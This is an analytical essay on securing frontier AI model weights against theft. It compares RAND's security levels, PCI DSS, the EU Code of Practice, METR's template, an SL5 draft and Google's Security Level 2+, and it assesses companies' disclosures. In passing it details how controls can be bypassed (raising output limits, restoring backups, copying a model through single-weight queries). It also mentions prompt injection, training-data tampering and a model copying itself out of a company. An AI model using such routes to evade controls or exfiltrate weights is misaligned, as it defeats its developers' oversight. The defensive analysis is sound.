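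These comparisons concern what companies intend to do, though, and RAND wanted people to understand what the companies' measures achieve. Even the meaning of the goals can change. Painter describes SL3 as security that can deter non-state hacking groups, and a December 2026 news report on OpenAI and Anthropic described level 3 similarly. Neither description includes insiders, who make up half of RAND's definition. Painter was giving a quick summary in a talk, but a company that understood SL3 this way, and didn't check RAND's list of SL3 measures, could leave out most of its defences against its own staff.

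Painter says that companies rarely ask why a framework should include particular security measures, because many have deep expertise of their own. They want to know what other companies commonly commit to. Their expertise supports leaving the choice of controls to them, but they also look to one another to decide how much to promise. If those promises consist of goals, a security team learns which level its competitors have chosen but little about the work that went into it.

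The difference matters most for small companies. Painter recalls someone at a frontier developer with about 30 employees saying that the security requirements might force the whole team to stop research and work on security. Such a company would find it much easier to adopt the SL3 goal and decide that its existing controls were good enough. It could then claim the same level as a company that had spent years on security work.

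A better reply is that RAND's attacker tiers can serve as the specification for a test. A developer could hire ten experienced professionals, give them several months and $1 million, and see whether they can steal the weights. It could give another tester an employee's access to simulate an insider. The test would not need a list of controls, and two companies that ran it could compare their results.

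Such a test would tell outsiders far more than a claimed level, but a few successful defences would not prove much. A system that the testers could break 45 percent of the time would still survive five attempts in a row about once in twenty. Private testers also can't fully reproduce an OC4 operation, which can draw on state powers. But Google and Anthropic want developers to withstand that tier once models can automate AI research.

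## The case for a fixed goal, a default list and a test of equivalence

A regulator or industry body could name the attackers that a developer has to withstand and publish a default set of controls. A developer could replace any of those controls, but only by showing that the substitute does the same job. RAND came close to this in 2024, when it suggested that companies compare their security with its benchmarks, but it didn't assign anyone to check the comparison.

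The procedure might work like this:

1. The publisher of the list sets the goal, such as withstanding OC3, RAND's tier of criminal syndicates and insiders.
2. For each control on the list, the publisher states an objective, meaning what the control should achieve against those attackers.
3. The developer either adopts the control as written or proposes a substitute. For a substitute, it records how the control works, why it meets the objective and how it performed in tests.
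4. An assessor who had no part in designing the substitute reads the record, devises new tests and runs them.
5. Testers attack the whole system with roughly the skills and budget of the attacker tier.
6. The developer and the assessor repeat the work every year and after any major change.

The attack on the whole system is necessary because substitutes that pass individual tests can still fail together. Suppose a developer replaces two controls with two features of the same AI chip, and each feature has a 10 percent chance of failing. The chance of losing both is 1 percent if they fail independently, but 10 percent if they fail only through a shared flaw in the chip.

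A default list mainly shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In the earlier example of a California developer with weights on a dozen laptops, the Attorney General would have to show, without a default list, that the laptops put the company below its promised level. With one, the developer would have to produce an assessor's test results and the record in which it justified keeping weights on laptops. If it had no such record, it would have broken the rule, whatever the experts thought of its encryption.

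### Precedents in factories and card payments

ISA/IEC 62443 is a family of standards for the control systems that run factories, power stations and similar plants. Like RAND's framework, it ties security levels to attackers. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 4 covers deliberate attacks by highly motivated people with sophisticated means, extensive resources and specialist skills. Each level adds requirements to those of the level below. Level 4, for example, adds a requirement that two people approve actions that could seriously affect the plant.

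The standards also have separate names for the level a plant's owner aims for (the target level), the level the equipment could provide if configured properly (the capability level) and the level the installed system provides (the achieved level). AI developers could easily borrow these terms. A company that wrote "target 3, achieved 2" would clear up much of the confusion about what "SL3" means in a safety framework.

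The payment card industry has clearer rules for replacing a control. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, gives companies that handle card data two ways to meet most requirements. Under the "defined approach", a company installs the listed control and an assessor checks it with the tests printed in the standard. Under the "customized approach", the company meets the requirement's stated objective with its own control, and the assessor has to devise tests for it. The Council expects this control to provide at least as much security as the listed one.

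*PCI DSS v4.0* (Goodspeed, 2022), an interview with the Council's director of data security standards, describes what the company and the assessor must each do. The company documents its control, analyses the risk to show that the protection is at least equivalent, tests the control and explains how it will maintain it. The assessor reviews all this and then tests the control independently. An employee of the assessment firm who helped design a control may not assess it or write its tests. According to WithPCI's copy of the standard, senior managers must approve the company's evidence, and the company must repeat the risk analysis at least every 12 months.

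The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* warns that incomplete paperwork may leave an assessor unable to confirm that a control is in place and working. Assessors also choose which machines, records and staff to sample, so a company can't steer them towards its best-run servers.

Some PCI DSS requirements have no objective for a customized control to meet, so companies have to follow them as written. A list for AI developers could likewise allow no substitute for an inventory of weight copies, because an assessor can't test the protection of a copy that nobody has recorded.

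The Council has a separate rule for companies that cannot meet a requirement because of a "legitimate and documented technical or business constraint". They may use compensating controls instead, which an assessor reviews every year. An AI standard would have to define such constraints carefully. A developer has a technical constraint if the chips it rents lack confidential computing. Dropping an approval step because it slows researchers down is a choice, but a developer might cite competition with other AI companies as a business constraint. If the assessor accepted that, developers could replace almost any control they found inconvenient.

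PCI DSS also addresses the worry that disclosure helps attackers. A company can keep the assessor's detailed report confidential and share a short attestation of compliance instead. Customers then know that an assessor has tested the controls, but not how the controls work.

Two features of the card industry are harder to apply to AI. The card brands and the banks that process payments decide which companies must comply, and shops need both to take cards, but AI developers don't depend on any similar group. PCI DSS also has no attacker tiers, so its assessors compare one control with another, which is easier than deciding whether a control would stop a foreign intelligence agency.

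### Replacing two-person approval

Suppose the default list for SL3 requires a second person to approve every session in which a researcher works with the weights. The stated objective is that nobody acting alone, including a thief who has taken over one employee's account, can obtain a usable copy. (The rule and all the figures in this example are invented.)

An assessor first needs to know how much the listed control, a second approver, reduces the risk of theft. If 50 people have access, and each independently has a 1 percent chance per year of becoming a thief or falling under a thief's control, there is about a 39 percent chance that this happens to at least one of them in a year, but about a 9 percent chance that it happens to two or more. Requiring a second approver therefore removes roughly three-quarters of the risk. The reduction would be larger if two thieves often failed to find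 each other, and smaller if one attacker recruited several people or if honest colleagues approved requests without reading them.

The developer wants to drop the approvals because its researchers start hundreds of sessions a day. It proposes instead to keep the weights on a server whose hardware limits total output to 1 gigabyte a month. The weights take up 1 terabyte, but the assessor follows RAND's advice and assumes that a thief might need only a tenth of that. Copying 100 gigabytes through the server would take more than eight years, however many researchers conspired. The output limit therefore protects against copying through the server better than the approvals, which two conspirators could defeat in an afternoon.

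The assessor then looks for other routes, using one person's access each time:

| Attempt | What happens | Meets the objective? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the weights out through the server | The limit holds | Yes |
| Raise the limit | A network engineer can do it alone | No |
| Restore a backup on another machine | The backup system has no output limit, and one administrator holds the key | No |
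| Carry a drive out of the data center | The drive is encrypted, and the key never leaves the server's hardware | Yes |

The substitute fails, but the developer can repair it by requiring two people to approve any change to the limit and by splitting the key to the backups so that neither holder can decrypt them alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest this kind of split as one way to enforce two-person control. The developer still relies on two-person approval after the repairs, but only for rare events, so its researchers no longer wait for a colleague each time they start work.

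Whether a substitute passes also depends on how the publisher worded the objective. A limit on outgoing data does not stop a researcher from altering the weights, whereas a second approver might have noticed the change. The limit is an adequate substitute if the objective covers only theft, but if it also covers tampering, as Google's framework has since April 2026, the developer needs another control. A carelessly worded objective could let a developer remove a protection that the author of the list had taken for granted.

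### The EU Code and METR's template

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already contains a default list and a rule for substitutes. Developers can sign the Code as one way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the final text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, each signatory defines a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers it expects. The signatory then implements the security measures listed in an appendix. If it departs from a listed measure, it must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the change to the EU's AI Office. It must also explain how far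 its security aligns with standards or guidance such as RAND's report. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can download.

The Code is weakest on the goal, because it requires signatories to take their models' capabilities into account but sets no minimum skill or budget for the attackers they name. Two signatories could implement similar lists and still plan for very different attackers, which is nearly the opposite of the problem with Google's framework. The Code also requires less evidence than the card industry does, since signatories must justify substitutes in writing but don't need an independent assessor to test each one.

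METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers who have to write such a policy. In an earlier version, based on the Code's third draft, METR summarized the requirement as security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". By August 2025, after the Code was final, METR had replaced this minimum in the summary with "robust" measures designed to protect against threat actors. Under the detailed section, the developer would define its attackers and then meet a list of objectives "and/or" follow best practices such as RAND's SL3 and SL4. Because of the "or", a developer could meet the objectives and ignore RAND's lists altogether.

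The August version of METR's template kept RAND's levels in its sections on particular dangers. It still called for SL3 for models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks or help non-experts make biological weapons. For models that automate AI research, the requirement went from "SL4+" to SL3 "or higher". That may not be a real reduction, because METR also changed the threshold so that the requirement applies to weaker models. The earlier threshold was the ability to substantially automate the research process. A model could cross the newer one by completing, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours.

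Both versions use "SL3 security goal" for cyberattacks but "SL3 standards" for biological weapons. A developer that copied the template could end up promising only a goal for cyberattacks and, on a natural reading, RAND's list for biological weapons. METR did not present the template as ideal, and in the November 2025 version it added that it did not believe the framework was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

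### A list for SL5

The most detailed recent attempt at a default list covers only the highest level, SL5. Thiergart and colleagues posted version 0.1 of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026, as a paper in May. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

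Nobody can put up a shielded building or redesign a chip in six months. The first version is therefore limited to requirements that take years to prepare:

| Area | What the draft requires | Why the work has to start early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buildings | Enclosed, shielded rooms without wireless devices, based on US intelligence agencies' rules for secure facilities | Builders have to include the shielding from the start |
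| AI chips | The chip, and not the computer it sits in, controls access to its memory; it runs only signed code | Chip makers have to add these features before they finalize a design |
| Networks | No connection to outside networks; each system that holds weights stays in one building, behind a physical limit on outgoing data | The rule affects where a company builds and may rule out training one model across several sites |
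| Staff | Five levels of vetting; only people at the top level may enter protected areas unescorted, and always in pairs | A company has to build up its own vetting and monitoring |

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the requirements as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls that high-security organizations already use. NIST leaves blanks in many of its controls for each organization to fill in. The draft fills in some of these, such as the location of double-door entrances, which it requires at every entrance to and exit from the protected areas. It leaves others open, such as the limit on outgoing data, which each company sets according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

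The draft has no general procedure for substitutes, but a few entries allow an equivalent. Racks that hold the most sensitive machines must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels across a stated range of frequencies, "or equivalent", and a laboratory can measure whether another design does as well. Equivalence is much harder to establish for staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues model theirs on US security clearances, but they doubt that a private company can find out as much about an applicant as a government can.

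The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is weakest on who judges compliance. A company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a building meets the requirements. That officer may also have planned the building, whereas the payment card rules barred people from assessing controls they had helped design. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

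### Cost and the supply of assessors

A substitute takes more work to approve than a listed control. *PCI DSS v4.0*, another post in the PCI Security Standards Council's series on customized controls, says these controls take more initial effort and suit companies with established risk management. A company that needs an assessor's help to design one may be a poor candidate. Starting to design one in the middle of an assessment will probably cause a long delay.

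A developer with 30 employees would probably follow the default list, which would at least save it from inventing its own security program. Google, with its own chips and data centers, has the best reasons to depart from the list, but it can easily afford to document and test its substitutes, so that cost is a weak argument for Google to make against a default list.

The security itself can cost far more than the paperwork. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would require tens of billions of dollars and argues that they are unlikely to exist without US government support. But most of that expense comes from the goal, because a developer that chose its own controls would still have to stop the same attackers. If its controls were much cheaper, an assessor would want to know why.

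The supply of assessors is a more serious problem. An assessor of the invented output limit would need to understand AI infrastructure, hardware and insider threats, and be independent of the developer. Many of the people who know these fields already work for AI companies or advise them. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft. Their involvement makes the requirements more practical, but none of them could independently assess their own company. A developer that hires its own assessor might also look for a lenient one.

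Two qualified assessors may reach different verdicts. RAND's experts disagreed about output limits, so the developer in the example might pass or fail depending on whom it hired. Publishing the objective and the required tests would reduce these differences, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement about what a state can do. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using state techniques that commercial testers cannot replicate. A credible test of equivalence for SL4 and SL5 therefore probably depends on governments' willingness to run it. Private assessors could start now on SL2 and much of SL3.

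### Slow revision and outdated lists

Official lists can take a long time to write. NIST published a concept paper on AI additions to its SP 800-53 catalogue in August 2025. In February 2026 it was still collecting comments on an outline of one addition, ahead of a first public draft. A frontier developer may release several models in that time. Smaller groups can move faster. METR issued at least three versions of its template in 2025, though a non-binding template needs less consultation than a standard.

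The right to substitute makes slow revision less harmful, because a developer that finds a better control can propose it at once. The Council added the customized approach to the card standard partly because new technologies often did not fit the old procedure. The SL5 draft has the opposite problem, since products on the market cannot yet meet some of its requirements. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that control access to their own memory, but they report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for this, and they are unsure whether suitable chips will arrive in time. Until such chips are available, every developer would need a substitute for that requirement and would find little guidance in the draft on how to judge one.

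Allowing substitutes does not help when a listed control has become too weak, because a developer has no reason to replace a control that is cheap and still counts as compliance. A list's author can reduce this danger by writing down the assumption behind each entry. The SL5 draft does this for its limit on outgoing data and requires other controls if the weights are no longer much larger than the outputs a company needs. Nobody can foresee every such change, so the testers who attack the whole system would need the power to fail a developer that has followed every entry on the list.

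## How much room the goal leaves: Google's Security Level 2+ set against RAND's SL3 list

The arguments for and against leaving controls open depend on how far a security goal determines which controls are needed. If only a narrow range of controls could stop criminal syndicates and insiders, a developer that names those attackers has more or less told readers what it must do. Readers learn much less if very different controls could meet the same goal. The clearest published case is Security Level 2+, which Google introduced in April 2026. Google names attackers who also appear in RAND's tiers and gives examples of the controls it means.

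Google DeepMind bases Security Level 2+ on RAND's SL2 and adds measures "designed to address risks from insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". RAND places these attackers in OC3, the tier that SL3 is supposed to stop. Google mentions OC3 in its reasoning about CBRN weapons but doesn't say that a system at 2+ would withstand OC3 attackers. Its goal is looser than RAND's standard that SL3 "can likely thwart" them, because even a weak measure could "address risks from" them.

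A level between SL2 and SL3 makes sense in principle, because RAND describes its tiers as thresholds along a continuum. But RAND never defined a goal for such a level, and neither has Google. Google's 2+ combines SL2's goal with two more kinds of attacker and some example measures, but Google doesn't state what outcome it aims for against those attackers.

### Google's six examples

Google lists six measures that 2+ "may include":

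| Google's example | How it works | Nearest entry in RAND's lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated insider risk teams | Specialists look for signs that an employee may steal or leak something, and investigate | Insider threat program (SL3) |
| Background checks and ID verification for staff with sensitive access | The company confirms who people are and looks for warning signs in their past | Background checks on all employees (SL3) |
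| Review of training data for tampering | Reviewers look for material that someone planted to give the model a hidden flaw | None |
| Sandboxes for untrusted inputs | A program opens a suspect file in a closed-off environment, so malicious code in the file can't reach other systems | None at SL3 |
| Advanced red-teaming | Testers attack the company's systems in the way a well-resourced adversary would | Advanced red-teaming (SL3) |
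| Proactive threat hunting, with incident response at all hours | Staff search for intruders who have set off no alarm, and a team is always ready to respond | Frequent compromise assessment (SL3); a response team on call 24/7 (SL2) |

RAND left training-data tampering out of its report because it is less likely to be part of a theft. Google also wants to prevent unauthorized changes to its models, so the review may well be worthwhile, but it would not stop a criminal group from copying the weights.

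Sandboxes are more relevant to theft, because one of RAND's 38 attack vectors is a prompt that causes a system to run the attacker's code. RAND's SL3 list calls for monitoring queries and blocking malicious ones, while a sandbox limits the damage from any that get through. Google's sandboxes are a useful control that RAND's list lacks, which supports the case for letting developers choose their own controls.

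The round-the-clock response team is harder to count as an addition, since RAND already lists one at SL2. Google doesn't adopt the SL2 list either, so readers can't tell what its baseline contains. Version 3.0 of the framework included a few examples for level 2, such as secure storage of models, but version 3.1 has none.

### RAND's list for the same attackers

The table below compares the main entries on RAND's SL3 list with what Google says in version 3.1 about 2+ and about its security in general. "Named" means Google mentions the same kind of measure, even if its version is less strict. "Partly named" means Google mentions only a broader category or one component.

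| RAND's measure at SL3 | What Google mentions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central weight storage: a few managed locations, with no extra copies by researchers | Nothing | Not named |
| Dedicated devices: machines that hold weights or encryption keys run no less secure applications | Nothing | Not named |
| Physical security: two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines, with frequent sweeps | Nothing at 2+ | Not named |
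| Restricted interfaces: staff use the weights only in ways that make copying hard | "Hardening" of access to unreleased model parameters, outside the 2+ list | Partly named |
| Limits on access: caps of 100, 50 or 20 people, and no permanent access | Identity and access management, without numbers | Partly named |
| Multiparty authorization: at least two people approve changes to sensitive code | Nothing at 2+ | Not named |
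| Anomaly detection: automated monitoring for unusual traffic, connections and queries | Threat hunting, and detection in general | Partly named |
| Compromise assessment: frequent checks for signs of a break-in | Proactive threat hunting | Named |
| NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent | Nothing | Not named |
| Insider threat program | Insider risk teams and background checks | Named |
| Advanced red-teaming | Advanced red-teaming | Named |
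| Honeypots: bait such as fake weights | Nothing | Not named |
| Two independent security layers | "Defense-in-depth" | Partly named |

Google's version is less demanding even for some of the measures it includes. RAND wants background checks on every employee, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Google mentions checks only for people with sensitive access and doesn't say how often it would repeat them. For red-teaming, Google doesn't say whether the testers would come from outside the company or get the code and employee credentials that RAND wants them to have.

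Google and RAND also use "layer" differently. Google says its Secure AI Framework builds security into every layer, from data and infrastructure to models and applications, so its layers are parts of the system, while RAND's are independent barriers. A company could secure every part of its system and still have only one barrier between a thief and the weights.

Most of the measures Google names concern its staff or the search for intruders, while most of the measures it omits from RAND's SL3 list concern the weights themselves, including where the company stores them and who can copy them. This is a large gap in a defence against insiders. Google mentions only part of each of the three components that RAND singles out as critical or foundational to that defence: reducing the number of people with access, hardening the interfaces against copying, and building defence in depth.

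An invented example shows why the number of people with access matters. Suppose 1,000 employees can copy a model's weights, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance per year of trying to steal them. The chance that at least one tries in a given year is about 63 percent. If better screening halves each employee's chance of trying, the overall chance falls to about 39 percent. If the company instead lets only 100 employees copy the weights, it falls to about 10 percent.

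Screening also does nothing to stop a criminal who takes over an honest employee's account, because the employee has already passed the background check. RAND notes that reducing insider risk helps against outsiders who pose as insiders, but this depends on the measure. Requiring a second approver, for example, can stop someone with a stolen password.

Insider teams can still be useful. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed worrying or changed behavior before the arrest. A team could act on such warnings, but apparently nobody had noticed any in the other 60 percent or so.

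Restricted interfaces don't depend on anyone noticing an attempted theft, but they can disrupt research. RAND warns that even a function that returns a single weight is unsafe, because an engineer could copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. For researchers who fine-tune models, RAND instead suggests two narrow functions that don't reveal the weights. One runs data through the model and returns the final layer's results. The other passes corrections calculated from those results back through the model and returns the corrections for the inputs. Many existing tools for debugging models or studying their internals would not meet RAND's standard, because they need full access.

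The rest of the SL3 list covers the wider company:

- **Updates:** staff devices must install critical security updates within two days, and production systems within seven.
- **Software:** the company tracks every program on its devices and frequently compares the software that protects the weights with a secure reference copy.
- **Suppliers:** any supplier that could reach sensitive material needs security comparable to the company's own.
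- **Networks:** devices must comply with security policies before they can connect, and this includes printers and thermostats.
- **Security staff:** at least one person has hands-on experience with attackers as capable as a state's.

Google's general commitments overlap with some of this, but it doesn't set comparable requirements for 2+.

### What Google leaves for levels 3 and 4

In two footnotes, Google gives examples of what its higher levels may add. RAND already asks for several of them at SL3:

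| Google's level | What it may add | Does RAND ask for it at SL3? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Prevention of unilateral access | Yes, through multiparty authorization |
| 3 | Prevention of data exfiltration | Yes, through restricted interfaces |
| 3 | Hardened infrastructure | Yes, through many separate entries |
| 4 | Isolation of model weights | Partly: dedicated machines at SL3, a physically separate setup at SL4 |
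| 4 | Enhanced data center security | Partly: guards or locks and regular sweeps at SL3, stronger guarding at SL4 |
| 4 | Further hardening and a minimal attack surface | Largely, though RAND goes further at SL4 |

The attack surface is everything an attacker could try to break through, such as a network connection or outside software. RAND calls aggressively reducing it the key theme of SL3, but Google first mentions minimizing it at level 4. Google may well start reducing it earlier, since its level 4 example could refer to a further reduction.

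The footnote on level 3 also shows a problem with identifying a level by its attackers. Google aligns its level 3 with RAND's SL3 but names almost the same attackers for its level 2+, so a reader who knew only the attackers could hardly tell levels 2+ and 3 apart. The clearest difference Google describes is that level 3 adds three kinds of control. Google may also expect level 3 to stop these attackers more reliably, but it doesn't say how reliably 2+ should stop them.

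### Controls that Google may have anyway

Google may use security measures in its data centers that its text doesn't mention. It says its overall security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, and that it penetration-tests its security infrastructure, a measure also on RAND's SL3 list. In 2024, Google DeepMind listed limiting access to the raw files of its most valuable models as a possible measure, which it may well have adopted.

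At least one of the six examples for 2+ appears to be in place already. In a passage about employees who might misuse a model, Google describes background checks and access restrictions as established baseline controls and concludes that the current risk of such misuse requires no further mitigations. The passage concerns misuse rather than theft, but it suggests that 2+ partly describes existing practice, in which case the new level may have required less new work than the list suggests.

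Google may also keep its weights in a few central places. RAND calls this critical even at SL2, so a company that followed the principles behind SL2 would probably do it. But Google has set RAND's measures aside, so its use of SL2 as a baseline doesn't show that it centralizes its weights.

Google's framework links to public pages about its Secure AI Framework and its common infrastructure. The Secure AI Framework's six core elements, such as automated defences and end-to-end risk assessments, are too general to fill any of the gaps in the comparison. A more detailed account of Google's infrastructure could fill a gap only if the control it described also covered the model weights. For example, a rule that two people must approve any change to the software behind a company's public services would not stop a lone researcher from copying a model out of a research cluster.

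### A tightening or a label

Level 2+ improves on the level 2 that Google recommended in version 3.0 because it adds insiders, whom SL2 leaves out. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI welcomes the change as especially valuable now that more people recognize insiders as a serious risk. Google's new examples are also more specific than the old ones. For instance, outsiders can ask whether Google has a dedicated insider risk team, and the answer should be yes or no.

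An intermediate level is also compatible with RAND's general advice that companies put mature versions of one level's controls in place before investing in the next, since costs rise steeply. A company that has finished SL2 could reasonably start with the parts of SL3 that are easiest to add. But RAND also advises companies that need to climb several levels quickly to begin early on the measures that take longest, and Google's examples include few of these.

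Comparing Google's goal with RAND's list supports a less favourable reading. Google names the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, but only some of the measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum against them. Because Google names both insiders and outside groups, it can't justify leaving out measures by saying it is concerned with only one of them.

Google's concern about slowing research may explain why 2+ omits many of the measures on RAND's SL3 list, which would make 2+ a deliberate compromise. The measures Google names for 2+ mostly create work for security staff, while the missing access caps, second approvals and restricted interfaces would slow down researchers. This concern doesn't explain the lack of honeypots, which would hardly affect researchers.

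Google has raised its security goal since version 3.0, but the measures it names still fall well short of RAND's SL3 list. Google doesn't claim that Security Level 2+ is equivalent to SL3, so the label isn't false. But a reader who sees that 2+ covers "insider threats" could easily assume that it would stop a determined insider, which Google has not said.

### How far the attackers determined the controls

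Two developers could both meet SL2 and adopt all six of Google's examples but protect their weights very differently. The first might let 1,000 researchers work directly with the weights on its servers. The second might keep the weights on dedicated machines, give 100 researchers access through a server that limits output, and require two people to approve any change to that limit. Both would fit Google's description of 2+, although a single disgruntled researcher would have a far better chance of stealing the weights from the first.

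Google's choice of attackers narrowed the options somewhat. A developer that had no measures against insiders, or had prepared only for casual hackers, would clearly fall short of 2+. But naming the attackers did not determine how many people can access the weights or whether one person can copy them alone.

A supporter of open controls could object that 2+ is too easy a test, because Google never set an outcome for it. At level 3, where Google uses RAND's full SL3 goal, it does mention preventing unilateral access and exfiltration. This is some evidence that a stricter goal leads a developer towards the controls on RAND's list, but it's weak because Google had already read RAND's report and had listed limits on unilateral access in 2024. Google also says only that level 3 "may" include these measures, and it doesn't specify how many people must approve access or how much data may leave the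 system.

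## What outsiders can find out about the controls behind a claimed level

A developer that names only the attackers it aims to stop can still choose from many different controls, so outsiders need other evidence of which ones protect its weights. They can look for it in frameworks, safety reports and audit certificates. A few security specialists have also said publicly which RAND level they think the companies have reached.

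### Grades for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues wrote it for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. A company scored 0 percent on a criterion its framework didn't mention, and up to 100 percent on one it covered in exemplary detail. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two other researchers reviewed all 780 scores, and the team published its reasons for each.

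Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent. A company that matched the highest score among the 12 companies on each criterion would reach 54 percent overall. The scores are low partly because they measure a young industry against the standards of much older ones. A score of 18 percent doesn't mean a company has 18 percent of the safeguards it needs.

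Stelling and colleagues gave each framework separate scores for how clearly it defines the security that a dangerous model needs and how well it describes the security measures. Meta scored 75 percent for its definition and 10 percent for its measures, while OpenAI scored 10 percent for its definition and 40 percent for its measures. Google DeepMind also scored 75 percent for its definition, because it cites RAND levels and gives reasons for each. Amazon had the highest score for measures, 74 percent, for nearly three pages of detail that name specific encryption standards. xAI and Naver scored zero.

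Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 50 percent for a quantitative definition of the security required, largely because it refers to RAND. Only one other company scored above zero. Google's score seems generous, since RAND's goals contain no percentages and most of RAND's figures for the defence are in the lists that Google sets aside. Stelling and colleagues themselves call Google's phrase "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" a vague qualifier.

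The companies scored lower on showing that their measures would be sufficient. Amazon scored 50 percent for using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 25 percent for testing their measures. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for outside verification. Anthropic planned independent audits but had not made them mandatory. OpenAI required them for models of High capability but gave no details for Critical ones.

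Stelling and colleagues note that they graded companies' documents, not their practice. A company would therefore score well for detailed promises it ignored, and badly for a short framework even if its security were excellent. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also assessed whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good.

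G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, shows how far a grade can be from evidence of security. It had the top score for defining the security required, 90 percent, partly for a promise to make theft "highly unlikely" even for state-sponsored attackers. On RAND's scale, that promise would call for at least SL4. The score rewards G42 for stating it clearly, and a reader still has no idea whether G42 could keep it. (SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses.)

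The scores are also out of date for some companies. SaferAI finished its assessment before February 2026, so it graded Anthropic's version 2.2 and could not consider Google's Security Level 2+.

### What the developers disclose

Google publishes reports on how its models perform against the framework's thresholds. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in an older set but none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but none of the Critical Capability Levels. Independent groups also tested the model with their own methods.

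These tests measure how much Gemini could help an attacker, not how well Google could withstand one. They bear on the security of the weights only indirectly, through the RAND level that Google's framework recommends, and it recommended none for Gemini because the model stayed below every Critical Capability Level. The results would have been the same whether Google protected the weights with SL2 or SL4 defences, so they do not show that Google could stop any particular tier of attacker.

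Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes closer to answering the question, since it names ten controls on the weights and the attackers they are meant to stop. Anthropic also discusses weight security in an appendix on monitoring, as one of the measures that could block a model misbehaving inside the company. Such a model is a different danger from a criminal syndicate, though a limit on outgoing data would hinder both. A control that stops a model from copying itself may not stop an employee from taking the weights out on a drive.

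The list of controls is hard to use because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, and a caveat may be the most important thing to know about a control. In a hypothetical case, the rule that two people must approve access to the weights might exempt automated jobs, which any engineer could start. Anthropic would have a good reason to hide the exemption, because a thief would exploit it, but the public would see the rule without its main weakness. Redacting caveats tends to make security look better than it is, even when the company does not intend to mislead.

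Anthropic's concession in the report is more informative than its list. The company says that sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days are outside the scope of its protections. Companies don't usually gain by understating their security, although Anthropic has some reason to describe the whole industry as weak because it wants industry-wide rules. The concession is good evidence that Anthropic has not reached SL4. It is also evidence against SL3, which is supposed to cover insiders. Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop criminal groups, but that is a goal rather than a test result.

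OpenAI provides more information about outside checks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's security program is aligned with four ISO standards and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. In a Type II evaluation, an auditor checks that controls worked over a period of months, whereas a Type I evaluation covers their design on a single date. Two of the four ISO standards, 27018 and 27701, deal with personal data and have little to do with preventing the theft of model weights. OpenAI mentions certification only for ISO 27001.

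These attestations are evidence that OpenAI follows its own procedures, but they don't show whether it could stop a given tier of attacker. Suppose one procedure requires managers to check every three months who has access to the weights. If the auditor samples a few quarters and sees that the checks took place, the control passes, whether 30 people have access or 3,000. OpenAI also doesn't say which systems the auditors examined. Business customers are the usual readers of SOC 2 reports, so an audit might cover the services they buy and leave out the clusters where researchers train new models.

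Readers can learn more from OpenAI's description of its controls. It says it encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, logs access, limits the rate at which staff can query the model's parameters, and runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. It also mentions approval by more than one person. Several of these controls resemble entries on RAND's SL3 list, but OpenAI gives no numbers for them, just as Anthropic gives none for its data limits.

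OpenAI names this document as its framework under California's AI safety law, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Investigators could check whether the weights are encrypted. They would have more trouble holding OpenAI to approval by several people, because the document offers it only as an example of an access control, and the company might not be in breach if one employee copied the weights alone. A promise that names specific controls is still much easier to check than a promise to align with a RAND level.

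### Estimates of the levels companies have reached

No full assessment of a developer against a RAND level is public. The nearest thing is the *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. According to Faisal, Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

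Anthropic's objection is serious. Much of RAND's SL3 list covers things only an insider can establish, such as how many people can copy the weights or whether two security layers would fail together. Assessors without access have to rely on what a company publishes and what people who know the company are willing to tell them. They could still notice a large gap, but they could hardly tell a company that has just reached SL3 from one that has just missed it, and the reported result depends on that distinction.

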